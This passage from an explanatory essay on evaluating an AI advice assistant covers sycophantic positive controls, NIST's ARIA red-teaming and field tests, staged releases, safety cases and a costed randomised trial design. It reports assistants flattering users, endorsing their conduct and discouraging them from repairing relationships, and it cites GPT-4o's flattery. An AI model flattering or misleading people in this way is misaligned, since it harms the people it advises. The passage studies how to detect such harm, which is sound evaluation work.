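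A sycophantic assistant can meet these conditions. The one used by Cheng, Lee and colleagues endorsed people's conduct about as often as commercial models do, so its users faced little that they wouldn't face in ordinary life. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues gave people a sycophantic assistant for three weeks. In contrast, no ethics committee should let researchers give diabetics an assistant that advises them to stop taking insulin.

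Informed consent is difficult because a full warning would weaken the positive control. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants the chatbot's instructions, its persuasive effect fell by about half. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone beforehand that the versions differ and that some may give poor advice, then tell them afterwards which one they had. A committee should approve this before the study starts. The committee that supervised the studies by Akbulut and colleagues belonged to Google DeepMind, but independent academics chaired it. An outside committee would be more convincing for a study that the developer needs to pass.

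If the harm is too severe for a live positive control, researchers can test each step of detection separately. They can add dangerous replies to finished transcripts to see whether doctors catch them, and plant harmless errors in live conversations to see whether participants notice. They can also check whether follow-up surveys detect changes in medication that medical records confirm. These tests don't show how a real patient would respond to a dangerous reply, so they support a weaker claim than a live control would.

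### Checking the result against other evidence

#### NIST's ARIA programme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested the same applications in several ways and compared the results. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing: model testing with fixed prompts, red teaming by people who try to make the application fail, and field testing by people who use it normally. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, which planned meals, planned trips, or discussed television series without giving spoilers. The spoilers were a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. This avoids the ethical problem, but a model may guard spoilers less carefully than dangerous information.

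NIST (2025) published risk scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. One meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing but only 2.80 in field testing. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest that users may have missed problems that expert annotators saw, that the model may do badly on single automated prompts, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. The field tests offer some support for the first explanation, because annotators scored those conversations 3.56 and users scored them 2.03. But the annotators and users answered different questions, and the pilot had only 19 field testers. The pilot is valuable as a method because disagreement between two kinds of test shows researchers where to look next.

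#### Simulations checked with people

AnthroBench, an automated test of humanlike behaviour, shows how to connect simulated conversations to real users. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had one model play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four assistants. Three models labelled behaviours such as claiming to have a body or expressing empathy, and first-person pronouns were simply counted. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the cases first appeared after the first turn.

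The researchers then tested whether these behaviours affect people. They recruited 1,101 participants on Prolific and had each talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show either many of the behaviours or few. On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, participants rated the version with many behaviours 4.00 on average and the version with few 3.25. They also described the version with many behaviours in more human terms.

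The automated test therefore measures something that users perceive. But the two versions were very different, so the study doesn't show that people would notice the smaller differences between commercial assistants. Seeing an assistant as humanlike is also not a harm in itself. To study a harm the same way, a developer could test whether the assistant's rate of flattery in simulations predicts what real people do afterward.

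#### Real conversations and staged releases

If the assistant already has users, the developer can compare the trial's conversations with real ones, using a privacy-preserving system such as Anthropic's, described earlier. Suppose the assistant flatters users in 5% of the trial's conversations about family conflicts and in 12% of real ones. The trial would have understated the problem, perhaps because paid participants pushed back less. The developer still cannot tell from the logs what users did after a conversation.

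Donated chat histories can help support a safety claim, because researchers can also ask donors about their lives or, with permission, consult other records. But donors are volunteers and may differ from other users.

A developer can also release a new version in stages, starting with a random 1% of users, and compare them with those who still have the old one. With a million weekly users, the first stage would include 10,000 people. If the new version gave dangerous advice to one user in 1,000 each week, the developer could expect about ten cases in the first week and could withdraw it before the other 990,000 users were exposed. This works only if someone or something can recognise the dangerous advice, and the users who quickly noticed GPT-4o's flattery would probably not have noticed a wrong drug dose.

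### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. For the advice assistant, it could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence for it | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
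| The participants and their problems resemble real ones | Recruitment of existing users, comparison with logs | Subjects or groups that appear only in the logs |
| The study could detect the harm | Positive control | No measurable harm from the positive control |
| Any harm is below the margin | Randomised trial | An upper confidence limit above the margin |
| The assistant behaves the same after release | Analysis of real conversations, staged release | More harmful replies in real use than in the trial |
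| The result applies to the current version | Fixed model version, automated tests after updates | A change in the behaviour linked to harm |

The main claim depends on all five being true. If they were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 77%.

Averaging the evidence would hide a poor result in one part of it. ARIA's pilot avoided this in its overall score by using the highest risk score from its three kinds of test, so the meal planner scored 6.30 overall, however well it did with real users. *CIRCLE* (2026), a six-stage framework for evaluating AI in use, also combines field testing, red teaming and long-term studies. It aims to produce evidence that is comparable across sites but still reflects local conditions. Unlike CIRCLE, a safety case has to end in a specific claim that other people can try to refute.

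### A worked design for the advice assistant

The developer can't test every kind of advice in one study. Suppose it starts with relationship advice and wants to show that the assistant doesn't discourage people from repairing relationships after a conflict. This harm suits a first trial because earlier experiments found that sycophantic models reduce people's willingness to make amends, so the developer can use such a model as a positive control.

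Participants are adults in the United States and Britain who have recently asked a chatbot for personal advice and have an unresolved conflict with a partner, relative or friend. Each first writes an account of the conflict. Counsellors read it and exclude anyone for whom contacting the other person could be dangerous, such as people with abusive partners. The researchers also exclude people who are in acute distress, fail a trap question or submit an AI-written account. All exclusions happen before random assignment, and the main analysis includes everyone assigned.

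| Group | People assigned | Two 15-minute sessions a week for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant under test | 2,400 | Advice from a fixed version of the assistant |
| Comparison | 2,400 | A guided writing exercise without AI |
| Positive control | 600 | Advice from a sycophantic version of the assistant |

After four weeks, the researchers ask everyone, including people who stopped attending, what they have done about the conflict. Counsellors who don't know which group each person was in classify each answer as an attempt at repair or not. Where both people consent, the researchers also ask the other person in the conflict. They repeat the survey at twelve weeks as a secondary outcome. Counsellors also read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations to judge the advice.

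The developer sets the margin at 5 percentage points. It expects the sycophantic version to lower the share who attempt a repair by about 8 points, so even that version could pass with a margin of 10. An assistant passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the drop is below the margin. If 60% of the comparison group attempt a repair and 85% of each group answer the survey, a harmless assistant has a 90% chance of passing. The smaller positive control group gives a 90% chance of detecting the expected 8-point drop. The chance that both tests succeed is about 80%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. Using that threshold for the margin test would raise the number of survey answers needed in each main group from 2,040 to about 3,250.

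Recruitment may be the hardest part. If one worker in ten qualifies and half of those agree to take part, the developer has to screen 108,000 people. According to figures from Sehgal and colleagues, that is about 70% of the active Prolific workers in the two countries, so the developer would probably have to invite its own users as well.

The costs below are based on three hours per participant at $20 an hour, the rate Ibrahim and colleagues paid for AnthroBench. The other prices are rough guesses.

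| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Payments to 5,400 participants | $324,000 |
| One-minute screening survey for 108,000 people | $21,600 |
| Platform fees of one third | $115,200 |
| Counsellors' reading time | $56,200 |
| Ethics review and on-call support | $50,000 |
| Research staff | $150,000 |
| **Total** | **$717,000** |

Suppose 60% of the comparison group attempt a repair, 59% of those who used the assistant and 52% of those who used the sycophantic version. The drop for the assistant is 1 point, with an upper limit of 4.0, and the drop for the positive control is 8 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 12.8. The assistant passes, and the study has shown that it can detect the harm. The developer can then write:

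> The study enrolled adults in the United States and Britain who were in a conflict with someone close to them. Eight sessions with version 3.1 of the assistant over four weeks reduced the share who tried to repair the relationship by less than 5 percentage points, compared with a writing exercise without AI. The same study detected the effect of a sycophantic version of the assistant.

The people who didn't answer the survey could still change this conclusion. The upper limit is 1 point below the margin and 15% of answers are missing, so the assistant would fail if its users who didn't answer attempted repairs about 7 points less often than those who did. The developer should publish this 7-point figure next to the claim.

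Some people in the comparison group may have consulted a chatbot on their own. This would make the groups more alike and help the assistant pass, but it would also make the positive control's harm harder to detect. The researchers can ask about such use at the end of the study and invite participants to donate their chat histories.

### Objections to this kind of study

*It is too slow.* The main result takes about five months, with two for approval and one each for recruitment, use and analysis. A developer that updates its assistant every month would always be testing an old version.

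The developer doesn't need a full trial for every update. In the trial, it can record how often each version endorses what users have done. Suppose this happens in 30% of the tested assistant's replies and 70% of the sycophantic version's. The developer can then measure the same rate for an update in simulated conversations within a day. If the rate is still about 30%, the trial result is reasonable evidence about the new version, but if it has risen to 45%, the developer needs a new trial. An update could also harm people in a way that this measure doesn't capture, for example by giving the same bad advice more persuasively, so the developer should also release updates in stages and repeat the full trial from time to time. If it can't wait for any of these checks, it can still release the update without making the safety claim.

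The worked design costs about $717,000 and covers one harm in two countries. For a product with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, that is less than a tenth of a cent per user, so the largest developers can afford many such studies. Small developers can't, but they could share facilities such as FRAME, a centre at Virginia State University that, according to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), tests commercial AI systems with large panels of remote participants.

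Even a well-funded trial is too small to rule out a slight increase in a rare harm. If a harm happens to one person in 1,000 anyway and the developer wants to rule out one extra case per 10,000 people, it needs about 2.1 million people in each group. Only staged releases and analysis of real conversations reach that scale, but they usually have weaker measures of what happened to the user.

Ethics largely rules out the most important studies. Researchers can give a flattering assistant to people who have argued with a friend, but they can't give a dangerous one to people who are suicidal. Evidence about the gravest harms has to come from tests with simulated users, expert review of replies, and monitoring after release. A developer can use these methods to show that dangerous replies are rare in the situations it tested, but not to establish how often people in crisis come to harm. It should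 also have people ready to respond to the cases its tests miss.
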